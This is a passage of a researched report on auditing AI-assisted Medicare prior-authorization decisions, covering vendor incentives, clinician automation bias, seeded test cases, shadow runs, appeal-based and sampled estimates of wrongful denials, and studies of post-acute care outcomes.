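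CMS has stronger powers outside the formula. Under its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, it can demand a corrective action plan, withhold payment or remove a vendor from the programme. Removal could be a serious deterrent. In the example, another 100 wrongful denials would earn the careless vendor about $218,000. If the vendor expected to make $20 million from the rest of its contract, a rise of just over one percentage point in its chance of removal would cancel that gain. But the threat works only if CMS finds the errors. CMS promises regular audits in the same document but doesn't state how many denials they will cover.

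Under the rules, vendors have also been exempting some doctors and other providers from review since July 2026. Each exemption lasts at least a year. To qualify, a provider must submit at least ten requests and have at least 90 percent approved. A vendor can lower that bar but not raise it. Vendors earn nothing from exempt providers, so a vendor may gain by keeping some providers just below the bar. An auditor could test for this directly by counting the providers with approval rates slightly under 90 percent. An unusually high number would be a reason to look more closely.

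None of this proves that a vendor refuses care wrongly. Reviewers have professional licences and consciences, and a vendor that hopes to sell its software elsewhere has a reputation to protect. CMS could still remove the incentive to refuse. GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid* (2026) explains that CMS pays Medicare's regular contractors for the cost of their reviews. Those contractors therefore earn no more by refusing care than by approving it.

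But such a contractor has little reason to look hard for waste. A fee for each review, plus a bonus for accuracy, would deal with both problems if independent clinicians measured accuracy by checking approvals as well as refusals.

### WISeR's first year

CMS supervised its vendors from the start. It requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal, and doctors who resubmit a request can ask to discuss it with a clinician with relevant expertise. It also planned to track emergency visits, unplanned hospital admissions and deaths. Between January and March 2026, it wrote to four of the six vendors about problems, according to Hanson's Newsweek article based on the released letters, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*.

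| Vendor | Problem CMS raised | Vendor's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took full responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Zyter (Arizona) | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Joined a month late; said the faults were technical and did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix (Washington) | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | No written reply in the released records |
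| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Online portal not working after CMS had extended the deadline | No written reply in the released records |

Only the letter to Virtix questioned which requests a vendor was refusing. The other letters mostly concerned delay and poor administration. These can also harm a patient in pain, but they aren't evidence that the vendor was refusing care to increase its pay.

The letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for them. EFF's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes denial data from an earlier release in the same lawsuit. Two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. By contrast, Innovaccer's *CMS WISeR Model* (2026), a presentation to Ohio doctors, gives an approval rate of about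 80 percent.

These rates don't measure how many refusals were wrong. CMS chose services with a history of waste and fraud, so a careful reviewer should refuse some requests, and others will fail because a document is missing. Vendors are also hard to compare because each covers a different state. Virtix may be stricter than Innovaccer, or doctors in Washington may have sent weaker requests than doctors in Ohio.

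The records also contain evidence that vendors do not always act in their financial interest. About a month before launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would automatically approve every request until it was. This protected patients from an untested system, even though approvals earn the vendor nothing. Innovaccer said it had lacked time for full testing with doctors and other providers, and EFF notes that CMS launched the programme only six months after announcing it.

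Some problems continued after launch. By September, CMS had required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour limit on decisions, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). In April, CMS delayed adding two services, including deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, to allow more time to prepare (Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*).

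There is less evidence about patients. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals used to complete in about two weeks. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who spent ten hours on the road to get one back injection, because he learned only on arrival for his first appointment that he needed approval. Use of the reviewed services fell soon after the launch, but the first study of the programme could not determine whether patients had needed that care (University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*).

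The main official finding against WISeR came in May 2026, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the notice launching WISeR was a rule that CMS should have sent to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO's finding did not address whether vendors' decisions were correct.

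Congress has so far left WISeR running. In June, a House committee approved a bill that would bar federal money for it (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*), but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal, with the parties on opposite sides (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). WISeR was still operating in early December 2026 under a temporary spending law due to expire on 11 December. Opponents could try to add a ban to the next spending bill.

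### Does human review protect patients?

CMS, UnitedHealth and many other insurers say that a clinician makes every refusal. How much this protects patients depends on what the clinician does before signing.

The best-known warning comes from Cigna, a large US insurer. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's software flagged claims for tests or treatments that Cigna did not accept for the patient's diagnosis, and that its doctors then signed the refusals in batches. According to internal records, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Patients later sued Cigna in California.

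Cigna replied that the software simply matched codes, did not use AI, and was used for routine, low-cost services. It also said nobody lost care, because the reviews took place after treatment. Patients could still face a bill. If the reported times are right, the doctors can't have read the patients' records. An auditor who only checked for a doctor's signature on each refusal would have missed this.

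Clinicians who do read the file may still defer to the software. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after being shown ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from about 82 to 46 percent.

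Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, found a smaller effect in a larger experiment. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose written cases. Without help, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. An ordinary AI model improved their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one reduced it by about 11. Explanations of how the biased model reached its answers did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

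People don't always defer, though. The employment caseworkers mentioned earlier mostly ignored their tool. The clinicians in these two experiments were making diagnoses, and nobody was judging them on savings. An insurer's reviewer may face a quota or a target as well as a score, so results from hospitals are only a rough guide, and the insurer has to test its own reviewers.

### Seeded cases

An auditor can test reviewers by putting cases with known answers into their ordinary queue. She takes old requests, removes the patients' identities, and asks several independent clinicians which requests meet the coverage rules. She keeps the cases they agree on, attaches a wrong recommendation to some, and counts how often reviewers correct it. Reviewers should know that the queue contains test cases, but not which cases they are.

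Some of the seeded requests should deserve refusal. Otherwise a reviewer who approved everything would get a perfect score.

Testing reviewers with 100 cases in which the software wrongly recommends refusal gives a usefully precise result. If reviewers correct 60 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for their correction rate is about 50 to 70 percent. Adding these cases to a queue of 10,000 requests would increase the workload by only 1 percent.

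The result also helps interpret the override rate. In the earlier example, reviewers overrode 20 of 1,000 recommended refusals. If they catch 60 percent of errors and all 20 overrides were right, about 33 of the recommended refusals were wrong and reviewers missed about 13 of them. This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as the seeded ones. The auditor left borderline cases out of the test because her clinicians did not agree on them. Those cases are harder to spot, so reviewers probably missed more than 13.

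### Hiding the score at random

Seeded cases measure how often reviewers miss errors, but not whether the software's recommendation caused them to. To find out, the auditor can show the recommendation for a random half of real requests and hide it for the rest. The software still records a recommendation for every request, so she can compare reviewers' decisions on similar cases with and without it shown.

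Suppose reviewers refuse 60 percent of requests when they can't see the software's recommendation to refuse, and 80 percent when they can. With about 80 such requests in each group, the test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. An insurer with thousands of requests a month could repeat the test for each service and look for smaller effects.

If reviewers decide differently when they see the software's recommendation, the change isn't necessarily harmful, because the recommendation may reflect something they would have overlooked. The auditor can check by giving each request to two reviewers, only one of whom sees the recommendation. Independent clinicians then judge the cases on which the two disagree, without knowing which reviewer saw it. If the clinicians mostly side with the reviewer who didn't, the recommendations are making decisions worse. To protect patients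 during the test, the insurer can approve any request that either reviewer would approve.

### Running the whole process in shadow

Before launch, a shadow run can cover the threshold, the reviewers and the decision letters as well as the model, while the insurer's existing process makes the actual decisions.

Imagine a shadow run on 2,000 requests that cost $3,000 each.

| Outcome | Requests | Of these, met the coverage rules |
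|---|---|---|
| Both processes approve | 1,550 | Not checked |
| Both refuse | 200 | Not checked |
| Only the new process refuses | 200 | 120 |
| Only the existing process refuses | 50 | 20 |

The new process refuses 150 more requests, saving another $450,000. When independent clinicians read the 250 cases on which the two processes disagree, they find that the new process wrongly refuses 120 patients whom the existing one approves, and approves 20 whom the existing one wrongly refuses. It therefore adds 100 wrongful refusals, and $300,000 of the extra savings comes from care that patients were entitled to. The clinicians should also read a sample of the cases on which the processes agree, since both can be wrong.

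A shadow run can catch administrative faults too. If Zyter had run its whole process in shadow for a few weeks, someone would probably have noticed that no decision letters were going out.

The run before launch is a weaker test of financial pressure. Reviewers may take more care when they know someone is studying them, or less care when they know their decisions don't count. The vendor also earns nothing from refusals during the run, so it may become stricter once payment starts. The auditor should keep the results and compare them with decisions on similar requests a few months after launch.

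CMS could test the effect of payment more directly by sending a random sample of each state's WISeR requests to a second vendor that receives a flat fee per review. Both vendors would then judge the same doctors' requests under the same rules. If the vendor paid a share of the savings refused more of them, independent clinicians could read the disputed files and determine whether it was finding more waste or refusing more care that patients needed.

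## Estimating how many denials are wrong

Several of those tests need independent clinicians to read refused requests, because insurers' published figures don't show how many refusals were wrong. KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight* (2026) points out that insurers don't have to publish their reasons for denying requests. People who want to estimate the error rate therefore tend to use data on appeals, but those data are consistent with almost any rate.

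### The alleged 90 percent error rate

The families suing UnitedHealth base their 90 percent error rate for nH Predict on appeals. Their *Class Action Complaint* alleges that over 90 percent of denials are reversed, in an internal appeal or before a federal administrative law judge. They make the allegation "upon information and belief", which means they believe it but do not know it first-hand.

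According to the same complaint, only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, so the 90 percent can only be an *overturn rate*, the share of appealed denials that are reversed. Out of 10,000 denials, these figures would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. They give no evidence about the other 9,980 denials. A critic who applies the 90 percent to every denial and gets 9,000 mistakes is missing that evidence, and so is an insurer who says that only 18 mistakes came to light.

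The complaint's 0.2 percent figure is also a poor guide to Medicare Advantage, because it comes from a KFF study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which mostly cover people under 65. According to KFF, Medicare Advantage members and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of prior authorization denials in 2024.

### What appeals can establish

Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal, and r the share of those appeals that succeed. Assume for now that every reversal marks a wrongful denial and that every denial upheld on appeal was right. The denials that nobody appealed could all be right or all be wrong, so:

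a × r ≤ share of denials that are wrong ≤ a × r + (1 − a)

If patients appeal 12 percent of denials and win 80 percent of those appeals, at least 9.6 percent of denials are wrong. The upper limit is 97.6 percent, which assumes that the 88 percent nobody appealed were all wrong too.

The latest full figures for Medicare Advantage hardly change this. KFF found that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024 and wholly or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the denials that patients appealed. Therefore, between 9.3 and 97.8 percent of denials, or about 380,000 to 4 million, were wrong.

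The newer figures for 2025 don't allow the same calculation. Large Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed denials of standard requests that year, according to KFF, but they did not have to publish how many appeals they received. Some did so voluntarily. Select Health's *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* reports 2,461 denials of non-urgent requests, 152 appeals and 147 reversals.

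| Denials | Appealed | Reversed, of those appealed | Lowest share wrong | Highest share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| One Select Health plan, 2025 | 6.2% | 96.7% | 6.0% | 99.8% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | 95.4% |
| Figures in the complaint | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% | Almost 100% |

The width of each range equals the share of denials that nobody appealed, so a higher overturn rate doesn't narrow it. Even if patients appealed half of all denials, the range would be 50 percentage points wide.

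Patients and doctors choose which denials to appeal, so the other denials may not resemble the appealed ones. If they mostly appeal when they have a strong case, the remaining denials are right more often than the appealed ones. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, made this point about older people with cognitive decline in Connole (2026), *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*.

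### Why a reversal may not mean a mistake

Insurers object that many reversals follow new information. AHIP, their trade association, told Connole that doctors' offices often leave something out of the first request and supply it on appeal. A patient's condition can also change. A man who could manage at home on Monday may need a nursing facility after a fall on Wednesday, so the denial and its reversal would both be right.

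An insurer may also reverse a denial to avoid further review. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds a denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the plan's star rating, the government's public score for quality. Medicaid and marketplace plans have no such automatic review. In 2025, Medicaid plans reversed only 47 percent of appealed denials and marketplace plans only 43 percent, according to KFF. The gap between these plans and Medicare Advantage is what we would expect if outside review makes insurers more willing to reverse denials, though the plans also differ in other ways.

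If a third of the 2024 reversals came from new information or a wish to avoid review, and those denials were right when the insurer made them, the range would fall to 6.2 to 94.7 percent. An insurer can also wrongly uphold a denial, which would raise the upper limit again.

A missing document makes it less clear what counts as a wrongful denial. If a therapist's notes never reached the insurer, the patient may have qualified for care even though the reviewer had no way to know it. An auditor should count denials where the patient met the coverage rules separately from denials where the file already showed it. The first count measures what patients lost, and the second measures how well reviewers did their job. Yaver suggests requiring insurers to explain each reversal, which would help separate the two.

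### Reading a random sample

A random sample of denials avoids the bias that comes from looking only at those that were appealed, because every denial has a known chance of selection. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) used this method in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). It collected every denial that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019 and drew 250 prior authorization denials at random, of which 247 were eligible. Experts in Medicare's coverage rules reviewed the files, and physicians judged medical necessity in the cases that depended on it.

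The reviewers found that 33 of the 247 denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). After weighting the sample, HHS OIG estimated that 13.3 percent of denials were for care that traditional Medicare would probably have covered. Insurers reversed more than 80 percent of appealed denials that year, so using the overturn rate as the error rate for all denials would have overstated it about sixfold.

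One insurer refused to cover a $112 walker for a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare's rules contain no such limit. Another refused to cover a stay in a rehabilitation hospital for a 68-year-old who had broken a femur and developed pneumonia after surgery. It suggested a nursing facility or care at home, but the physicians concluded that the patient needed closer medical supervision. Insurers also asked for records they already had, then refused coverage when the doctor didn't send them again.

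Within three months, insurers had reversed only about a fifth of the wrongful denials. They reversed every wrongful denial in the sample that somebody appealed, so most of the others stood because nobody appealed them.

The study also gives some support to the insurers' point about new information. In 2019, patients appealed 7.5 percent of denials, so insurers reversed at least 6 percent of all denials. But HHS OIG estimated that only 2.8 percent of denials both involved requests that met the coverage rules and were reversed within three months. So perhaps half of all reversals involved requests that had not met the rules. The comparison is rough because the 2.8 percent estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.4 to 5.7 percent and the two figures cover different groups of insurers.

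#### How precise the estimate is

For a simple random sample of 250 denials, of which 13 percent are wrong, the 95 percent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.13 × 0.87 / 250) ≈ 4.2 percentage points

The true share is therefore probably between about 9 and 17 percent, a far narrower range than the one from appeals. The range would be about the same whether the 250 cases came from 12,000 denials or 4 million. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many cases.

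HHS OIG's own interval is somewhat wider, at 8.9 to 19.3 percent. HHS OIG sampled the insurers with the most denials less heavily so that they wouldn't have to supply too many files. Each case from the two largest insurers represented about 104 denials, compared with 21 for the smallest, so a few cases had a large influence on the result.

#### Objections to the 13 percent

AHIP called the report misleading because insurers had approved 95 percent of requests in 2018. If insurers deny 5 percent of requests and 13 percent of those denials are wrong, they wrongly refuse about one request in 150. AHIP's point is fair for the typical request, but HHS OIG also calculated that, at the rate it found in that week, the 15 insurers would wrongly refuse about 85,000 requests a year.

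HHS OIG could show that insurers had denied these patients care that traditional Medicare would have covered, but it could not always say whether they had broken the rules by doing so. CMS told HHS OIG that plans could add their own clinical criteria as long as these didn't contradict Medicare's. For example, Medicare doesn't require an X-ray before a CT scan, but CMS might still have allowed a plan to require one.

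CMS tightened those rules starting with the 2024 plan year, so the 2019 rate may be out of date. If it still applied, about 545,000 of the 4.1 million denials in 2024 would have been wrong. CMS audits samples of denials but, according to HHS OIG, does not calculate an error rate from them.

Other audits may define "wrong" differently. HHS OIG's *Health Share of Oregon Did Not Always Comply With Federal and State Requirements* estimated that 21 percent of one plan's denials in 2023 broke at least one rule. The violations included late notices and failures to consult the doctor, which can harm patients but don't show that the patients qualified for the care.

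### Denials of post-acute care

In June 2026, the HHS Office of Inspector General published two reports on requests that 19 Medicare Advantage insurers handled in June 2024. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers skilled nursing facilities. *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers long-term care hospitals, which treat people with several serious conditions for more than 25 days on average, and rehabilitation hospitals. The table lists both reports' results, taken from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), and the range that the appeals formula gives.

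| Type of care | Denied | Appealed, of those denied | Reversed, of those appealed | Possible share of denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13–77% |
| Rehabilitation hospital | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13–82% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17–99% |

The lower overturn rates don't mean that fewer patients were affected, although the 95 percent rate attracted most of the attention. For every 100 requests for a long-term care hospital, insurers denied 65 and later reversed about eight of those denials. For every 100 requests for a nursing facility, they denied 12 and later reversed about two. A denial delayed care by five to six days on average, according to KFF.

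naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, handled half of the nursing-facility requests. It denied 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for insurers that did the work themselves and 9 percent for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97 percent of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of its appealed denials, according to the Becker's article *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

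These figures make the complaint's 90 percent more believable as an overturn rate, but they concern admission to a facility, while the lawsuit is mainly about when payment stops during a stay. In July 2026, two senators asked UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana how many members received notices that their coverage was ending, how many appealed, and how many won (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*). Even if the companies answer fully, their data would provide only another overturn rate.

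Auditors can use large differences between groups to decide where to look. Insurers denied 40 percent of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in nursing homes, but only 11 percent of requests from everyone else. This may be because some residents needed only the everyday help they already received, or because reviewers assumed this without checking. Overturn rates for denials of rehabilitation hospital care ranged from 14 to 86 percent by insurer, which could reflect differences in first decisions, in who appealed, or in how insurers handled appeals.

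HHS OIG plans to have reviewers read medical records for a sample of post-acute requests, as it did for the 2019 denials. Its *Medicare Advantage Organizations’ Use of Prior Authorization for Post-Acute Care* (2024) lists one project under way and gives fiscal year 2028 as the expected completion date for the series. Until then, the error rate for post-acute denials remains unknown.

### Sampling refusals before launch

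An insurer can estimate how many denials are wrong before its system refuses anyone. During a shadow run, the auditor draws a random sample of the requests the new system would refuse. Clinicians who can't see the system's output apply the coverage rules to each file. The auditor should mix in requests the system would approve, because clinicians who receive only refusals already know what the system decided.

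In a shadow run, a clinician can judge the denial of a nursing-facility stay better by examining the patient than by reading the file. The 81-year-old man with the broken hip is still in the facility on the day the system would have stopped paying, so the clinician can see whether he still needs skilled care.

Before anyone opens a file, the owners should decide how many wrongful denials will stop the launch. Suppose they decide that no more than 10 percent of denials may be wrong, and the auditor samples 300. If the system can launch only when clinicians find 19 or fewer wrongful denials, a system that is wrong 10 percent of the time has about a 2 percent chance of passing, and one that is wrong 5 percent of the time has about an 88 percent chance. If the limit were 30, which is 10 percent of the sample, the system that is wrong 10 percent of the time would pass about half the time.

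The owners should limit wrongful refusals per 1,000 requests as well as the share of refusals that are wrong, because a system with a lower share can still harm more patients. A system that refuses 50 of every 1,000 requests and gets 20 percent of those refusals wrong harms 10 patients. One that refuses 200 and gets 10 percent wrong harms 20.

Insurers should also sample denials of expensive or urgent services separately. HHS OIG found too few wrongful denials to estimate rates by type of service, and an insurer that draws one overall sample could easily miss a high error rate in rehabilitation denials among thousands of denials for routine scans.

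### When the reviewers disagree

Clinicians make mistakes too, and even a few can distort the estimate when most denials are right. Suppose 10 percent of denials are wrong and each clinician judges 90 percent of files correctly. In 100 denials, one clinician would identify nine of the ten wrong ones but also mislabel nine of the 90 right ones, and so would count 18 wrong denials instead of ten. If three clinicians judge each file independently, the estimate depends on how many must agree that a denial was wrong.

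| Rule for counting a refusal as wrong | Share the audit would report |
|---|---|
| One clinician reads the file and calls it wrong | 18% |
| At least two of three call it wrong | 12% |
| All three call it wrong | 7% |

HHS OIG's method was closer to the strictest rule. If the first physician thought the care was unnecessary, the denial normally counted as correct. If the physician thought it was necessary, a panel of three had to agree. The experts in coverage rules also saw the insurer's reasons for the denial, which may have influenced them. Both features probably made the 13 percent estimate too low. The figures in the table don't apply directly, because the physicians discussed cases together.

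Clinicians can reasonably disagree about a denial, because a standard such as "reasonable and necessary" leaves room for judgement. An auditor should report these split decisions separately, for example as 8 percent of denials that every clinician called wrong and another 6 percent on which they differed. Whoever sets the launch rule has to decide in advance whether split decisions count as wrong denials. If many decisions are split, the insurer may need to clarify its criteria before automating them.

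### Requests that nobody makes

Re-reviewing denials can't detect care that doctors never requested because they expected a refusal. Suppose 1,000 patients qualify for a treatment, but doctors request it for only 900, and the insurer wrongly refuses 45 of those requests. An audit of the requests would find that 5 percent of them were wrongly refused, but 145 of the 1,000 patients, or 14.5 percent, went without approval. If doctors then stop requesting the treatment in cases the insurer usually refuses, the refusal rate will fall while more patients miss care.

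The number of requests per member varies widely among insurers. In 2024, UnitedHealth received 1.0 per member and denied 12.8 percent, while Elevance, another large insurer, received 3.0 and denied 4.2 percent. Both therefore denied about 13 requests per 100 members. KFF suggests that the volume of requests depends on how burdensome each insurer's process is, as well as on members' health, which services need approval, and which doctors are exempt. A low volume alone therefore doesn't show that doctors have given up on making requests.

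To find missing requests, an auditor has to start with patients. She could draw a random sample of members who left hospital after a broken hip, ask clinicians which of them qualified for rehabilitation, and check how many of those who qualified had a doctor who requested it. She needs to do this before launch and again some months later, because doctors don't see refusals during a shadow run, so any effect on their requests can appear only after launch.

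## Telling waste from care that patients needed

An audit of denials can show how often patients met the coverage rules, but not whether the refused care would have improved their health. A patient can meet the rules for care that wouldn't help, or be refused helpful care because the rules don't cover it.

| | Care would have improved health | Care would have made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Request met the coverage rules | The insurer broke the rules and harmed the patient | The insurer broke the rules, but the patient's health did not suffer |
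| Request did not meet the rules | The insurer followed the rules, but the patient lost useful care | The insurer avoided waste |

Savings don't distinguish these cases. An insurer that refuses $2,500 of nursing-facility care saves $2,500 in all four.

To find out whether care improves health, researchers have to compare patients who received more of it with similar patients who received less. Most such studies compare Medicare Advantage with traditional Medicare, and two problems can make Medicare Advantage look better than it is. People choose their coverage, and Medicare Advantage members tend to be healthier than other people of the same age and sex. Plans also earn more for members with more recorded diagnoses, so their records can make members look sicker than they are. Suppose a plan's members and a group of traditional Medicare patients are equally ill, and 10 percent of each group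 die. If the plan's extra diagnoses raise its predicted death rate to 12 percent, a researcher who adjusts for recorded illness would wrongly conclude that the plan had saved two lives per 100 patients.

### Shorter stays in nursing facilities

Evidence from the largest recent study favours cost control. In *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries*, Roy, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) compared 1.3 million Medicare Advantage patients with 2.2 million traditional Medicare patients, all hospitalised in 2015 or 2021. Medicare Advantage grew quickly between those years. The researchers looked for 2021 members who resembled people in traditional Medicare in 2015, and so had probably joined because more plans had become available. They compared the change in this group with the change in matched traditional Medicare patients. This method, called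 difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between the groups and trends that affect both.

| Outcome in the 100 days after hospital | Difference in Medicare Advantage (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Days in a nursing facility, among patients who went to one | 6.3 fewer (5.8 to 6.8) |
| Days of home health care, among patients who had it | 3.6 fewer (2.9 to 4.3) |
| Return to hospital | 1.5 percentage points lower (1.2 to 1.8) |
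| Death | 0.3 points lower (0.1 to 0.6) |
| Better function during a nursing-facility stay | 2.7 points higher (2.1 to 3.4) |

Members were slightly more likely than other patients to enter a nursing facility, so the savings came from shorter stays. This is good evidence that many stays in traditional Medicare last longer than patients need, as we would expect when Medicare pays facilities by the day.

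The study provides less evidence about the patients an insurer is most likely to harm. Roy and colleagues excluded anyone who had used a hospital, nursing facility or home health care in the previous 100 days, and anyone whose hospital stay lasted more than 30 days. They also could not include patients who went to rehabilitation hospitals.

The matching did not remove every difference in who enrolled. In the Medicare Advantage group, the share of patients who also had Medicaid fell from 43.6 percent in 2015 to 20.9 percent in 2021, compared with a fall from 19.8 to 12.0 percent in the other group. The researchers adjusted for this, but poorer patients may also differ in ways not recorded, such as whether they have a suitable home to return to. The adjustments also relied on recorded illness and frailty, so more thorough recording by plans could still make their results look better than they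 were. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the 2015 patients in the Medicare Advantage group were in traditional Medicare, as in its methods section, or in Medicare Advantage, as in its results section. If they were already in Medicare Advantage, the comparison doesn't measure the effect of joining a plan.

Patients' accounts are less favourable. In *Postacute Care Services Use and Outcomes Among Traditional Medicare and Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries*, Achola, Stevenson and Keohane (2023) studied 2,357 people who had used post-acute care and found that fewer Medicare Advantage members than traditional Medicare members reported improved function. Their study was far smaller than Roy and colleagues', and differences in who enrols could explain some of the gap. But Roy and colleagues had no reports from patients. They also did not measure the work done by relatives, which they warn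 may increase when paid care is shorter.

### Fewer places in rehabilitation hospitals

A plan can also save money by sending a patient to a nursing facility instead of a rehabilitation hospital, which costs substantially more and gives intensive therapy under a physician's supervision. The study that deals best with enrolment and recording used retirees from Ohio's state retirement system, which had placed all its Medicare-age retirees in one Humana Medicare Advantage plan. In 2016 the system gave them money to buy their own coverage instead, and about three quarters moved to traditional Medicare.

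*Postacute Care for Medicare Advantage Enrollees Who Switched to Traditional Medicare* (Huckfeldt, Shier and colleagues, 2024) used this change to compare Ohio's retirees with other Humana members in Ohio and with Kentucky retirees whose mandatory plan continued. The study covered 4,613 hospital stays for strokes and for fractures that needed hip or leg surgery. Ohio's retirees had not chosen their original plan, and the researchers included all of them whatever they chose next, so individual choices can't explain the results. The researchers also did not adjust for patients' other recorded illnesses, because plans record these more intensively.

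The share of Ohio retirees who went to a rehabilitation hospital rose by 9.7 percentage points relative to other Humana members, from a base of 5 percent. Deaths and returns to hospital within 30 days did not change significantly. This is only weak evidence for the cheaper care because the study was small. The 95 percent confidence interval for deaths ran from 1.6 points fewer after the change to 4.0 points more. Since the change moved about 70 percent of patients out of Medicare Advantage, traditional Medicare could have prevented up to 2.3 deaths per 100 patients who switched, or added up to 5.7. Thirty days is also too short to tell which patients regained the ability to walk.

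In *Association of Medicare Advantage Enrollment With Post-Acute Care Use* (*Journal of the American Geriatrics Society*, April 2026), Lake, Mor and colleagues found harm in a much larger sample of 148,396 hospital stays for stroke and 126,046 for hip fracture. They applied difference-in-differences to the spread of Medicare Advantage between 2012 and 2017, using counties where it grew quickly.

| Difference in Medicare Advantage, in percentage points | Stroke | Hip fracture |
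|---|---|---|
| Patients who went to a rehabilitation hospital | 8.9 fewer | 14.4 fewer |
| Deaths, all markets | 0.6 more within 30 days (0.01 to 1.19) | 1.3 more within 90 days (0.52 to 2.08) |
| Deaths within 90 days, in markets that used rehabilitation hospitals most | 2.0 more (0.82 to 3.18) | 2.3 more (0.93 to 3.67) |

If Medicare Advantage caused these differences, one extra patient died for every 77 with a hip fracture, and one for every 43 in the markets that used rehabilitation hospitals most. The evidence is stronger for hip fracture than for stroke. The interval for stroke barely excludes zero, and the study measured deaths at both 30 and 90 days for each condition, which made a significant result by chance more likely.

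Enrolling healthier people and recording their conditions more fully would normally hide harm from private plans, so neither readily explains extra deaths. But the people who joined as plans spread may have been frailer in ways nobody recorded, or local hospitals may have changed at the same time, and either could explain the deaths.

*Comparative Effectiveness of Inpatient Rehabilitation Versus Skilled Nursing Facilities* (2025) supports the idea that the type of facility matters. It examined 55 hospitals that closed their rehabilitation units between 2009 and 2017, which changed where patients went regardless of their insurance. Going to a nursing facility instead of a rehabilitation unit was associated with 90-day mortality 6.5 percentage points higher after a stroke and 5.8 points higher after a hip fracture. The researchers warn that unmeasured differences between patients could have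 influenced these results. If the hip fracture figure is right, diverting 14.4 percent of patients would add about 0.8 deaths per 100, more than half of the increase that Lake and colleagues found. However, less intensive care was not always worse. Stroke patients whom the closures redirected to home health care were more likely to settle successfully at home.

Lake and colleagues suggest that sending sicker patients to nursing facilities "may create a dangerous mismatch between patient needs and provider capabilities". The rehabilitation hospitals' trade association quoted that passage in the *American Medical Rehabilitation Providers Association's Comments on MedPAC's April 2026 Public Meeting* (2026). The association's members would gain from more referrals, but it also cites MedPAC's own figures. Among patients due to move to a rehabilitation hospital, Medicare Advantage members had hospital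 stays 32.3 percent longer than comparable patients did. The extra days in the hospital could also affect recovery.

The favourable and unfavourable findings may both be right. Roy and colleagues studied nursing-facility and home care but not rehabilitation hospitals. Lake and colleagues found harm mainly where patients had often used those hospitals. Many people can probably leave a nursing facility several days earlier without harm, but some people with a stroke or broken hip need more intensive care than a nursing facility can give.

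### Ambulance trips to dialysis

The best evidence on prior authorization itself comes from the ambulance programme that Medicare began in 2014. *Evaluation of the Medicare Prior Authorization Model* (Asher, Contreary and colleagues, 2021), conducted for CMS, compared eight states and the District of Columbia, which introduced the requirement in two stages, with 13 states without it. All the patients had traditional Medicare, so neither choice of plan nor plans' recording of diagnoses could distort the results. The evaluation focused on people with kidney failure or severe pressure ulcers, who accounted for more than 85 percent of claims.

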